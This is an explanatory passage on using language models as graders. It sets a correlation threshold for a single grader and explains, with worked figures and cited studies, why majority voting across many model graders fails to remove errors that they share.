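As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a grader is worthwhile if the squared correlation between its marks and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation for the grader in the worked example is 0.65 overall, but only 0.04 on the conflict items. It would make more sense to have people mark all of the conflict items and use the grader for the rest.

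### Why a panel cannot average away a shared belief

Developers who cannot afford many human labels may use several graders instead. Like averaging over answers, averaging over graders reduces independent errors, but not an error that all the graders make because they share a belief.

Majority voting can make the result worse. Suppose the worked example used nine graders instead of one, all with the same error rates but otherwise voting independently. The panel is almost always right on the ordinary items. On the conflict items, each grader accepts a correct answer with probability 26.8%, so a majority accepts it only 6.4% of the time. The panel's raw score is 63.5%, barely closer to the true 70% than the single grader's 62.1%, and the panel gives almost no credit on the conflict items. Majority voting helps when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but a firm belief that is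 false or irrelevant makes each voter more likely to be wrong.

Real panels also agree when they are wrong. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the models had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

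Choosing models from different companies did not solve this. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and a panel with the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel's 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the full panel's figure to 1.94. With an average correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of such graders would be equivalent to at most $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes. Samples of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

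Weighting the graders by their accuracy hardly helped either. The best reliable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent votes would have achieved. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar overlap between typed decision models and ordinary language models. The same prompts tended to overturn the verdicts of both, with a correlation of 0.95.

A panel can still reduce random error, and its disagreements can direct people to doubtful items. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the pairs where it was unanimous and 63.1% of the rest. To catch a belief that all the panel's members share, the developer needs outside evidence, such as a source the graders must consult or a person who reviews some of the unanimous verdicts.
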